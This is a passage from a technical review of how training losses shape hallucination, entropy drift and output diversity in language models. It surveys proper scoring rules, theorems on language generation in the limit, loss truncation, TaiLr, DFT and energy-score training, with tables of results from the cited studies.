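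In the birthday example, a learner with only a corpus is led to the same guessing by other strictly proper scores, so the logarithmic form of cross-entropy is not essential. Suppose the model can choose only how much probability to give the 200 people as a group. The Brier and spherical scores then have their optimum at 20%, just like cross-entropy. Reverse KL has its optimum at zero, but computing it requires p, which a corpus does not supply, and anyone who knew p would already know the missing birthdays.

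### Errors that do not need calibration

Calibration may not be essential either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to Kalai and Vempala's original setting, in which true statements are rare and no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. They look only at how much probability the model puts on statements outside its training corpus. They prove that if it puts 1% there, its expected rate of false statements is almost 1%, whether or not it is calibrated. Within this setting, only a model that never says anything new avoids these errors. The role of cross-entropy is then limited to setting how much probability goes to new statements.

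Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of the models' outputs that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges said were not reviews. This is weak evidence about large language models, because they can often extend a pattern correctly.

A model can also make errors because it is too simple for its task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". The trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it gives both sentences the same endings and is wrong at least half the time on average. When every question has one right answer and the model can't abstain, their bound doesn't include δ, so the errors occur under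 any loss.

Limited memory can have a similar effect even if the corpus contains every fact. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that judges claims after storing a limited number of bits per fact. The facts follow no pattern and are rare among the plausible claims, and every other claim counts as false. They prove that under the logarithmic loss, the best use of the memory gives every fact the same high confidence and each false claim either that same confidence or zero. With b bits per fact, a share 2⁻ᵇ of false claims gets the high confidence, or about one in a thousand at 10 bits. No confidence threshold can filter out these claims without rejecting the facts too.

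Guo and Li tested this by training small transformers on 15,145 random strings and by fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 ID numbers or ISBNs. The small transformers assigned some false strings as much confidence as true ones, roughly as the theory predicts. In both experiments, the models' scores carried roughly 12–22% more information about each fact than the theoretical minimum for their losses.

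The logarithmic loss determines the shape of these errors, but not the underlying trade-off. Any method that accepts or rejects claims needs about 10 bits of memory per fact to keep its false-acceptance rate at one in a thousand while accepting every fact. If it can reject half of the facts, it needs only about 4 bits per fact. As the number of possible claims grows, a method that accepts no false claims would need unlimited memory unless it rejected everything. These results concern judging claims rather than generating them, but they suggest that changing the loss cannot make up for a lack of capacity.

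### Ways out

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. They point to several models that never hallucinate:

- a model that answers "I don't know" to everything;
- a model that repeats text from an error-free corpus;
- a question-answering system with a database and a calculator, which says "I don't know" whenever neither supplies the answer.

A model with q = p would make no errors either, but learning it exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

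The first three escape the bound by having a large δ. Abstaining is the most practical of them, but training with cross-entropy on ordinary text does little to teach it. "I don't know" is a valid output under the theorem, yet a calibrated model produces it only as often as it appears in the corpus, and people seldom write that they don't know a fact such as a stranger's birthday. Later training can change how often a model abstains, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage abstaining by rewarding guesses.

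External information helps for a different reason. A search engine can supply the missing birthday, so the model does not need to have memorised it. If the search fails, the model must again either guess or abstain.

### Validity against breadth

All these ways to avoid hallucination restrict what a model can say. In another branch of theory, which began with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), researchers study whether a learner could avoid falsehoods without this restriction.

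In this theory, a language is an infinite set of strings, which can stand for all the true statements. An adversary picks a target from a known, possibly infinite list of candidate languages and reveals its strings one at a time. The learner never sees a false string labelled as false. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it outputs only new strings from the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can do this for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that for most such lists, no learner can work out which language is the target.

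As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, the algorithm builds a chain of candidate languages that contain every string seen so far, each a subset of the one before, and outputs strings from the last one it has reached. Eventually the target language joins the chain. Every later candidate is a subset of the target, so the outputs are valid, but they may come from an ever smaller part of it. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) calls this a trade-off between validity and breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had left open whether the trade-off was necessary.

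A simple family of languages shows why a learner cannot always cover its whole target without errors. Let language m contain all the integers from −m upwards, and let one more language contain all the integers. A learner that only outputs new positive numbers is always right. Suppose, though, that a learner eventually covers the whole of any target in the family without errors. An adversary lists the numbers of language 1 until the learner's range matches language 1. It then reveals −2 and lists the numbers of language 2 until the range matches that, and it continues this way through every later language. In the end the adversary has listed every integer, so the target was the language of all integers. But the learner kept returning to ranges that were too small, which contradicts the assumption.

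In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved this far more generally, for learners that receive random samples from the target. If no learner can identify the target from a list of candidates, no next-token generator can reliably reach both full validity and full breadth, even with unlimited samples. Follow-up work removed the restriction to particular types of generator. If breadth is not required, a learner's chance of failure can fall exponentially with the number of samples.

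Kalavasis and colleagues also connect breadth to a finite forward KL and validity to a finite reverse KL. So for these lists of candidates, no learner that sees only true examples is guaranteed to eventually make both divergences finite. If the learner also sees examples labelled as false, this guarantee is possible for every countable list. They take this as theoretical support for training on feedback after pretraining.

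### What a small rate of hallucination allows

The impossibility result applies to a strict requirement, that the learner miss nothing. Kleinberg and Wei later measured breadth by density, the share of the target that the learner covers when the target's strings are listed in a fixed order. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, recount that for any countable list, a learner can reach a density of one half and still stop making errors. No learner can guarantee more, because it must not repeat the adversary's strings and the adversary can take the other half.

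Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) show that time pressure changes this. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, they give each string a deadline based on its place in the order and count only strings produced by then. They construct a list of candidate languages for which any learner that eventually stops making errors has a timely density of zero in the worst case, whatever the deadlines. The list contains a chain of growing languages, each very sparse within the largest one. While the examples fit a small language, an error-free learner has to stay inside that language, so it misses the deadlines for all other strings.

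A learner that sometimes risks an error can do better. If it may keep making errors as long as their share of its outputs falls to zero, it can reach a timely density of one half for every countable list, provided that the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's place. For instance, if the deadline for the string in place i is i², the share of errors can't fall faster than about 1/√t over t outputs, which is on the order of one in a thousand after a million outputs.

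Panigrahi and colleagues set no deadlines and find that allowing endless errors at a limited rate makes more collections of languages learnable, even if the rate falls to zero. They also construct, for every rate above zero, a collection that a learner can generate from at that rate but at no lower one. However, these collections must be uncountable, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already handles every countable one with finitely many errors. All the languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, so the result's practical relevance is unclear.

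None of these theorems involves a training loss. They concern what any learner could achieve against the worst possible target, usually given unlimited time, so they can't show that cross-entropy is worse than another objective. Many also don't account for how much probability a model gives to a string. As Kalai and Vempala noted, a model that gives every string some probability will hallucinate at some rate, however tiny. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues doesn't distinguish a rate of one in five from one in a trillion, though the difference matters a great deal to a user. It does establish that true examples alone often cannot rule out both errors. The loss can then influence which one a model makes.

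### Drift in long outputs

When a model generates a long output, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, but in pretraining it predicted the next token of text that people wrote. This mismatch adds a problem that has little to do with missing facts.

The first section's model, which puts 1% of its probability on impossible tokens, has a forward KL of only 0.01 nats per token, yet most of its 100-token outputs contain an impossible token. Forward KL weights each context by its probability under p, which is zero once the context contains such a token, so the loss doesn't constrain what the model does next. Suppose it then picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, which gives an entropy of 10.4 nats per token, and normal text has an entropy of 2. By the hundredth token, the model's average entropy is about 7 nats, while its loss on human text is still 2.01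 nats at every step.

This is an extreme case, but researchers have found a milder form in real models. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own outputs equals its cross-entropy on human text, as it would if q equaled p. Mark Braverman and colleagues reported in 2020 that language models start out nearly calibrated, but that their entropy per token rises as they generate more text, and the text gets worse. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang asked whether larger models avoid this problem. They tested four model families, from about 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions, with up to 1,024 tokens per sample.

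Entropy rose as the output went on in all three types of text. For Wikipedia and stories, it rose about as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap between entropy and loss as a power of model size and found an exponent of about −0.05 for these texts and −0.3 for code. With an exponent of −0.1, reducing the gap to a tenth would require a model 10¹⁰ times as large, compared with about 2,000 times as large at −0.3. The two newer model families did somewhat better, with exponents of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code.

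Their explanation again uses singletons. In a simplified model, generation goes wrong once it produces a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the item ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of producing a singleton falls with the number of training tokens m as m^(1/α − 1). Word frequencies in ordinary text have α near 1, so the exponent is near zero. The probability then barely falls as the corpus grows, because a larger corpus keeps adding new rare items. For the code data, α is 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33. The match with the measurements is encouraging but rests on only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say more are needed.

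In theory, even small per-token errors leave room for drift. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) restates a worst-case bound by Braverman and colleagues on the gap between entropy and cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens, even a forward KL of 1/T per token makes the bound larger than the highest entropy such a text could have. The bound doesn't prove that drift must happen, but the measurements show that it does.

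The slope formula above helps to explain why cross-entropy calibrates a model at one threshold but not in its entropy. If f is log q, the slope is the model's cross-entropy minus its entropy, so the two would match at an optimum if the model could make the corresponding change. That change raises the probability of every whole string to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1 over all possible strings, which is intractable. The usual temperature setting applies the same power to one token at a time, which gives a different distribution.

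Developers can keep long outputs coherent by lowering the temperature or cutting off improbable tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures reduce entropy but raise the loss on human text, which means the model covers less of what people write. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had the same two effects and left the largest models with too little entropy.

This drawback may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can calibrate entropy without raising the loss by adjusting each token's probability according to the expected entropy of what would follow it. The proof assumes that another model can predict this future entropy accurately. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. Ahmed and Singh use a version that needs less computation, looking a limited number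 of tokens ahead and computing the entropy for only a few candidates. In their tests on creative writing, summarisation and mathematics, it did better than the usual ways of cutting off improbable tokens, and its outputs were more diverse. They changed only the sampling method, so at least part of the drift can be corrected without changing the training loss.

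## Do losses with a bounded penalty reduce hallucination?

Cross-entropy puts no upper limit on its penalty. A word that the model gave a one-in-a-million probability adds about as much loss as twenty words at even odds. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to make models more accurate by capping this penalty or by skipping the examples with the largest penalties. Some of these methods reduce hallucination in summaries when the training data are noisy. But most of them also change the target distribution, so the model loses rare truths along with the errors, and few of the studies measured hallucination.

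### The complaint against log loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs news text with headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. For example, one headline says that Microsoft released its software on Thursday, but the text gives no day. The average log loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the others, so about a third of the headlines accounted for almost half of the total loss. A model can reduce that part of the loss only by learning to add details such as weekdays, and it will often get them wrong in its own headlines.

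*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains the same problem by treating a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. The nearly uniform part is a hedge that limits the penalty when an unexpected word appears. It is harmless when the model scores existing text, but when the model writes, the small chances of choosing an unsuitable word add up. Common sampling methods remove the hedge after training. Top-p, for example, keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a set total.

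The complaint is partly about the data. If one word in a thousand is an arbitrary surprise, every strictly proper score is optimized by giving surprises a probability of 0.1%. But as the first section showed, bounded scores penalize a model very little for leaving out rare outcomes, so training on the Brier score gives it almost no incentive to reserve probability for them.

A bounded penalty can help in two ways. If the loss is still proper, the data distribution is still optimal, so any benefit comes from changing the errors of a model that falls short of it. If the loss is improper, even a perfect learner would learn a distribution that differs from the data's.

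### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto wanted to minimise total variation, which is at most 1 however badly a model fits any one example. They could not minimise it directly, so they looked for an upper bound on it. The usual bound is Pinsker's inequality, which states that the squared total variation is at most half the forward KL. This bound is useless for the dropping model, which never mentions Callisto, because its forward KL is infinite.

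Their alternative is to remove a share c of the data and measure forward KL to what remains. If p′ is the distribution of the remaining data, then

TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(p′‖q) + 2c + c².

If we remove the 20% of the corpus that mentions Callisto, the dropping model fits the rest perfectly. The upper bound on its total variation distance from the full corpus is then 0.66, while the actual distance is 0.2.

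The method, called loss truncation, first trains a model normally on all the data. It then continues training but skips every example whose loss is in the top fraction c of recent losses. The Gigaword experiments use c = 0.6, and at that setting the inequality gives no information, because its right-hand side is at least 1.56 and total variation never exceeds 1. The triangle inequality gives a tighter bound, TV(p, q) ≤ √(½ KL(p′‖q)) + c, but this still allows a distance of 0.6 after perfect training. The method also discards good data. If 35% of the headlines are faulty, skipping 60% of all headlines removes at least 38% of the sound ones.

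Loss truncation is not proper, because its target is p′, not p. In Kang and Hashimoto's tests, which used a small recurrent network, it raised a quality score based on human judgments from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. Top-p sampling from the ordinary model did worse than loss truncation on both, scoring 0.67 for quality and 0.65 for diversity. Dropping unlikely examples in training reduced diversity much less than dropping unlikely words in sampling.

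Crowd workers also rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The truncated model scored 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for the ordinary model with beam search, which looks for one highly probable output. But the truncated model generated many headlines, and a second filter kept only the most probable tenth, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the loss. With this filter, the model's diversity score was 0.12.

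In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the loss without that filter. They fine-tuned BART, a model often used for summarisation, on five datasets and counted an output as a hallucination if it contained a name, date, number or similar detail that was not in the source. Such details count even if they are true. The table shows the percentage of outputs with a hallucination, from one run of each method.

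| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Truncation by loss on names and numbers | Unsupported sentences removed from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical summaries) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 |
| MedEasi (simplified medical text) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
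| XSum (news) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 |

Loss truncation helped on every dataset, but on three of the five, more than 40% of outputs still contained a hallucination. Flores and Cohan found that this happened because faulty and sound examples had similar losses. Before fine-tuning, their average losses were about the same. After one epoch, the faulty examples had a higher average, but the two groups still overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them.

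Most words in a faulty summary are ordinary, and they obscure the signal from the few that matter. When Flores and Cohan computed the cutoff from only names, dates and numbers, the hallucination rate on Cochrane halved again. However, a standard measure of overlap with the reference summaries also fell, from 37.6 to 21.8, so the model may have avoided some errors by leaving out information. On CNN/DailyMail, the simplest remedy, deleting unsupported sentences from the training summaries and keeping the usual loss, worked best by far.

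### TaiLr, GOLD and MixCE

Loss truncation either keeps an example or skips it, whereas *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) gives each token a weight. The paper first compares the gradients of cross-entropy and total variation. When a training example has probability p under the data distribution and q under the model, cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of q by 1/q. Total variation multiplies it by 1/p if q is below p, and by zero otherwise. If p = 0.001 and q = 0.000001, the factor is a million for cross-entropy and a thousand for total variation.

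But a corpus does not supply p. The obvious substitute is a distribution with all its probability on the token that occurred. The total variation between that and the model is 1 − q, where q is now the probability of the observed token. This is the improper linear score from the first section, whose optimum is to put everything on the likeliest answer. Ji and colleagues therefore mix the substitute with the model's own distribution, in shares γ and 1 − γ. The resulting loss, TaiLr, is cross-entropy with each token weighted by

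q / (γ + (1 − γ)q).

At γ = 0, every weight is 1 and the loss is cross-entropy. At γ = 1, the weight is q, which gives the gradient of the linear score. At γ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.91 and one with probability 0.01 has a weight of 0.09.

Integrating TaiLr's gradient shows that it has the same gradient as the loss −log(γ + (1 − γ)q)/(1 − γ), where q is the probability the model gives the target token. The γ inside the log keeps the penalty from exceeding 2.56 nats at γ = 0.1, or 11.5 nats at γ = 0.00001. The model therefore no longer needs to give every token some probability to avoid an infinite penalty.

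*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) proves that TaiLr is not proper, because its optimum gives common tokens too much probability and rare tokens too little. The paper also discusses GOLD (Pang and He, 2021), one version of which weights each token by √q. Setting that version's gradient to zero gives an optimum proportional to p², so it is also improper and sharpens the distribution considerably.

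In this example, a training corpus names moons of Jupiter but wrongly gives Titan 2% of the time. The table shows what a perfect learner would end up with under each of these losses.

| Loss | Europa | Ganymede | Callisto | Titan (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Brier or spherical | 0.490 | 0.294 | 0.196 | 0.020 |
| Loss truncation, c = 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Loss truncation, c = 0.216 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
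| TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0 |
| GOLD | 0.657 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Linear score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the improper losses lower the false answer's probability or remove it, but they do so based only on how often answers appear. They work well if errors are rarer than any truth worth keeping and the developer picks the right setting. With γ above one third, TaiLr would remove Callisto as well. Any of these losses would make an error more common if most of the corpus repeated it.

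TaiLr had little effect on diversity, at least at the settings Ji and colleagues chose. They fine-tuned a model to write stories and measured the share of four-word sequences that were distinct. It was 84.3% with cross-entropy, 85.6% with TaiLr, 76.5% with loss truncation and 47.0% with GOLD. For stories, TaiLr worked best with γ around 0.00001, where it differs from cross-entropy only for tokens to which the model gives almost no probability. For translation, the best γ was about 0.1, and BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 34.27 to 35.05.

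They also trained small models on text from a known distribution. TaiLr reduced the extra errors that build up when a model continues its own text, from 40.1% to 8.6%, which suggests that such a loss might limit the drift described in the previous section. They were partly motivated by reference texts that contain invented facts, but their summarisation test on Gigaword measured overlap with the reference headlines. Kang and Hashimoto point out that such measures also reward a model for imitating the invented facts.

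MixCE (Zhang et al., 2023) adds a reverse cross-entropy, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, to the usual cross-entropy. The added term is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer, so the optimum of the mixture is sharper than the data distribution. MixCE is therefore improper and should reduce diversity somewhat. It also has to approximate log p, because the corpus does not provide it. When Shao and colleagues ran MixCE on English–German translation, it raised BLEU only from 27.61 to 27.75.

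### Losses that favour recall

Verine and colleagues describe these methods in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that could occur in the data, and recall is the share of the data that the model could produce. The spreading model, which outputs Titan a fifth of the time, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, while the dropping model has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8.

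A real language model gives every string some probability, so its recall by this definition is always 1. They therefore also use a graded version with a parameter λ:

precision = Σ min(λpᵢ, qᵢ), recall = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ/λ).

A large λ is useful for detecting falsehoods, because q can be well above p without penalty, but any probability q assigns where p is zero still counts as an error. A small λ is useful for detecting omissions. At λ = 1, both measures equal one minus the total variation distance between p and q.

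Verine and colleagues show why raising the temperature, the usual way to get more variety, often fails. A higher temperature flattens the next-token distribution. Because only a few tokens are acceptable at most points in a text, this soon moves probability to unacceptable ones, and recall falls along with precision. Lowering the temperature reliably raises precision. They conclude that developers should train for recall first and then lower the temperature.

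They reverse three existing losses to do this:

- TruncR skips the examples the model finds likely, where loss truncation skips the unlikely ones.
- c-Div weights each token by q^(1−α). GOLD is the case α = ½, and values above 1 give extra weight to improbable tokens.
- λ-PR modifies TaiLr to target a chosen point on the curve between precision and recall.

These losses are improper in the other direction. The optimum of c-Div is proportional to p^(1/α), the same distribution you would get by training with cross-entropy and then sampling at temperature α. In the corpus with the Titan error, α = 1.4 raises the probability of Callisto from 19.6% to 22.4%, but also raises that of Titan from 2% to 4.4%. The penalty is also unbounded, because for α above 1 it grows even faster than the log loss as q approaches zero.

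Any advantage over raising the temperature must therefore come from how real models fall short of the optimum. Verine and colleagues found such an advantage in a simple arithmetic task where they knew the true distribution. Models trained with a larger α had a better combination of precision and recall once the temperature was adjusted. The results on language are more mixed. The next table gives their figures for Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, after fine-tuning on stories. The figures are percentages estimated from samples.

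| Loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| Loss truncation | 85.5 | 8.9 |
| TaiLr | 83.9 | 9.3 |
| GOLD | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| TruncR | 85.5 | 9.3 |
| c-Div, α = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 |
| λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 |

Here λ-PR improved recall with almost no loss of precision. On a fine-tuned Llama model, though, it raised recall from 4.4 to 26.9 but lowered precision from 83.3 to 57.1. Precision in this test measures how closely the output resembles human stories, not whether it is true.

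For programming problems, Verine and colleagues defined precision as pass@1 and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, so recall can rise simply because pass@1 falls. With Olmo-1B, c-Div raised recall from 36.6 to 46.1 but lowered precision from 42.0 to 30.1, so pass@100 fell from 78.6 to 76.2. With λ-PR, pass@100 fell to 54.5. For the Llama model, c-Div raised pass@100 from 47.8 to 51.6. Verine and colleagues add that the new losses can be less stable than cross-entropy.

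### Brier and spherical training

The Brier and spherical scores are proper and have a bounded penalty. Shao and colleagues applied them token by token. When they trained translation and summarisation models from scratch, the models trained with the logarithmic score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets. The spherical score came second and the Brier score last.

Gradient size may help explain this. At the start of training, a model gives each of 32,000 tokens about the same probability. The log loss then pushes up the observed token's logit (the raw number that is converted into its probability) with a strength of about 1, compared with about 0.006 for the spherical score and 0.00006 for the Brier score. The scores' performance followed the same order. Gradient size is only part of the explanation, because common optimisers correct for the gradient's overall scale.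 Shao and colleagues also note that they used settings developed for the log loss.

Switching to one of the other scores for only the last quarter of a translation model's training worked better. English–German BLEU rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and to 28.07 with the spherical score. Some gains were larger when teaching LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, to follow instructions. The Brier score raised the 7-billion-parameter model's English–German BLEU from 25.42 to 29.15. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's only from 29.35 to 29.54, though Chinese–English improved by almost four points.

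These gains are hard to credit to the bounded penalty. On smaller translation tasks, Shao and colleagues started with models trained using label smoothing, which teaches a model to give every token a little probability. Switching to the plain Brier score lowered average BLEU from 33.91 to 33.63. The best result, 34.49, came from a smoothed Brier score with the unbounded logarithmic term mentioned in the first section.

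As the bounded Brier and spherical scores improved late in English–German training, the log score became markedly worse. All three scores have the same optimum, so the model must still have been some way from it. On a test of open-ended questions, models tuned with the bounded scores did better overall, particularly at reasoning and extracting information, but those tuned with the log loss did better on writing, roleplay and science questions.

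Shao and colleagues did not measure hallucination, calibration or diversity. For translation and summarisation, they used beam search, which returns one highly probable output, so a model could lose most of its rarer answers without any change in its BLEU score. Better translations are therefore only weak evidence that a model invents fewer facts.

### Recent losses for fine-tuning

The linear score has returned as a loss for fine-tuning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced DFT, which multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the model's probability for that token, so the gradient is the same as for maximising the probability itself. According to the paper, this fits rare tokens less well but improves stability and calibration. The theory gives little reason to expect better calibration, since the linear score is improper and favours certainty. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*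 (2026), a study of training on long reasoning examples, describes the loss as recently popularised and uses both it and cross-entropy in its experiments.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most extensive comparison. It uses a family of losses, (1 − qᵃ)/a, where q is the probability the model gives the observed token. The family runs from the log loss as a approaches 0 to the linear score at a = 1. The push on the observed token's logit is qᵃ(1 − q). For a token with probability 0.01, the push is 0.99 under the log loss and 0.0099 under the linear score, a hundredth as large. For a token with probability 0.5, the push under the linear score is still half that under the log loss.

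Which loss works better depends on what the model already knows. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, gave the tokens in a set of worked solutions an average probability of 0.81. It averaged 22.7% on five mathematics tests after ordinary fine-tuning on these solutions, and 36.5% after fine-tuning with the linear score. Cross-entropy that skipped tokens with a probability below 0.2 reached 38.2%. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the losses performed about equally well.

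The result reversed for puzzles made of words drawn in text characters. The models had hardly seen such puzzles before and gave their tokens an average probability of about 0.01. A general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 35.2% of the puzzles after training with cross-entropy and none after training with the linear score, which left its answers less similar to the right ones than before fine-tuning.

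This failure follows from the bounded penalty. If the push on a token did not fade as its probability approached zero, the penalty would have to grow logarithmically, without limit. A bounded loss therefore can't teach a model much about anything to which it assigns almost no probability, whether a typing error or an unfamiliar fact. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) express this in terms of targets in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. For a token with probability 0.01, the linear score has the same gradient as cross-entropy with a target of about 0.02 for that token. The rest of the target is the model's own distribution, so it contains no information about better alternatives. They add a second model as a teacher to supply that information, and report better results in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tried.

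Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, also argue that a low probability does not distinguish a bad example from a useful new one. They fine-tune with ordinary cross-entropy and afterwards adjust how strongly the learned changes apply to each token. On three models, this method's average mathematics scores were 2 to 6 percentage points higher than DFT's.

These studies mainly report accuracy, but there is some indirect evidence on diversity. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions with several losses. The table shows percentages from one training run per loss.

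| Model | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@4 | Programming (MBPP+), pass@1 | Programming (MBPP+), pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.1 | 71.2 | 46.1 | 72.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.0 | 54.9 | 44.7 | 65.8 |
| DFT | 47.7 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 63.6 |
| Cross-entropy with preserved alternatives | 54.6 | 80.5 | 56.2 | 75.1 |

DFT did much better than cross-entropy with one attempt, but with four it lost most of that advantage, and in programming it did slightly worse. One would expect this if DFT's samples were more alike. In mathematics, DFT roughly restored the model's original pass@1 but left pass@4 well below its original level.

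The last row is the paper's own method, which keeps the unbounded cross-entropy loss and adds a penalty if the model weakens its earlier preferences among the other plausible tokens. It had the best pass@4 in both subjects. Some of the damage from cross-entropy may therefore come from weakening those preferences, which a developer can limit without bounding the loss.

A more direct study of hallucination after fine-tuning, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to a cause other than the size of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues taught models new facts and then tested them on old ones. After a model learned that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This did not happen when the new places had names like random codes, even with many new facts. Both kinds of name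 are new to the model, so a large initial loss can't by itself explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between similar names in the model's internal representations. They reduced the errors with self-distillation, which keeps the model's output distribution from drifting during fine-tuning.

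## What do energy scores, score matching and text diffusion change?

The losses above use the probability a model gives a token or an answer. A model that outputs continuous vectors, or that writes by gradually removing noise from text, often can't supply that probability. Researchers train such models with losses that need only samples from the model, the slope of its log density, or ratios between probabilities. In theory, these losses change less than one might expect, because the energy score generalises the Brier score and the usual text diffusion losses are upper bounds on forward KL plus a constant. In tests, small diffusion models have often hallucinated more than similar models that write from left to right, but part of the difference comes from how they generate text rather than from their training loss.

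### The energy score

Suppose a model's outputs are points in space and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two of them. When y happens, the energy score gives the model q the penalty

ℓ(q, y) = 2 · E‖x − y‖^α − E‖x′ − x″‖^α,

where E is an average, x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from q, and α is usually 1. The first term falls as the samples get closer to y. The second rewards samples for lying apart, and without it the best model would always output one central point. The rule is strictly proper for any α between 0 and 2, not counting 2 itself.

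If we set the distance to 0 for identical outcomes and 1 for all others, the first average is 1 − q(y) and the second is 1 − Σ qⱼ². The penalty is then 1 − 2q(y) + Σ qⱼ², which is the Brier score. The energy score therefore generalises the Brier score to outcomes that can be different distances apart. Suppose the data always lie at one point and the model puts a fifth of its probability at a distance d from it. With α = 1 the divergence is 0.08d, so an error ten times as far away is penalised ten times as much, whereas forward KL is 0.223 nats at any distance.

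At α = 2 the penalty is twice the squared distance between y and the model's average output, so any model with the right average scores as well as the true distribution. For example, if half the data lie at −1 and half at +1, a model that always outputs 0 does as well as a perfect one, although 0 never appears in the data. At α = 1 the perfect model does better, with a penalty of 1 compared with 2 for the model that always outputs 0.

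To estimate the score, a developer draws several samples from the model, doubles their average distance to y, and subtracts the average distance between pairs of samples. The estimate is unbiased and doesn't use the model's probabilities.

### Predicting vectors instead of tokens

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to reduce the computation needed to generate text. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which it can recover more than 99.9% of the tokens. The paper's model, CALM, predicts the next vector, so it needs a quarter as many steps as a model that predicts single tokens. CALM can't list the probabilities of all possible vectors, because there are infinitely many, but it can produce samples. Training compares eight of these samples with 100 samples of the true vector, which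 is slightly random.

The distances are between these learned vectors. Shao and colleagues note that the autoencoder is geared more toward recovering tokens than capturing meaning. A false continuation may therefore be close to the true one or far from it for reasons unrelated to its truth.

To test a model that can't report probabilities, they also estimate the Brier score from two samples. The estimate gains a point for each sample that matches the true text and loses a point if the two samples match each other. They combine the results for sequences of one to four tokens into BrierLM, where higher is better. For ordinary Transformer models, BrierLM followed cross-entropy closely, with a correlation of −0.97. The next table compares models trained on about 230 billion tokens and tested on Wikipedia text.

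| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 6.05 |
| Transformer, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.07 |
| Transformer, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 8.98 |
| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 5.72 |
| CALM, large | 735 million | 7.7 | 6.58 |
| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 8.53 |

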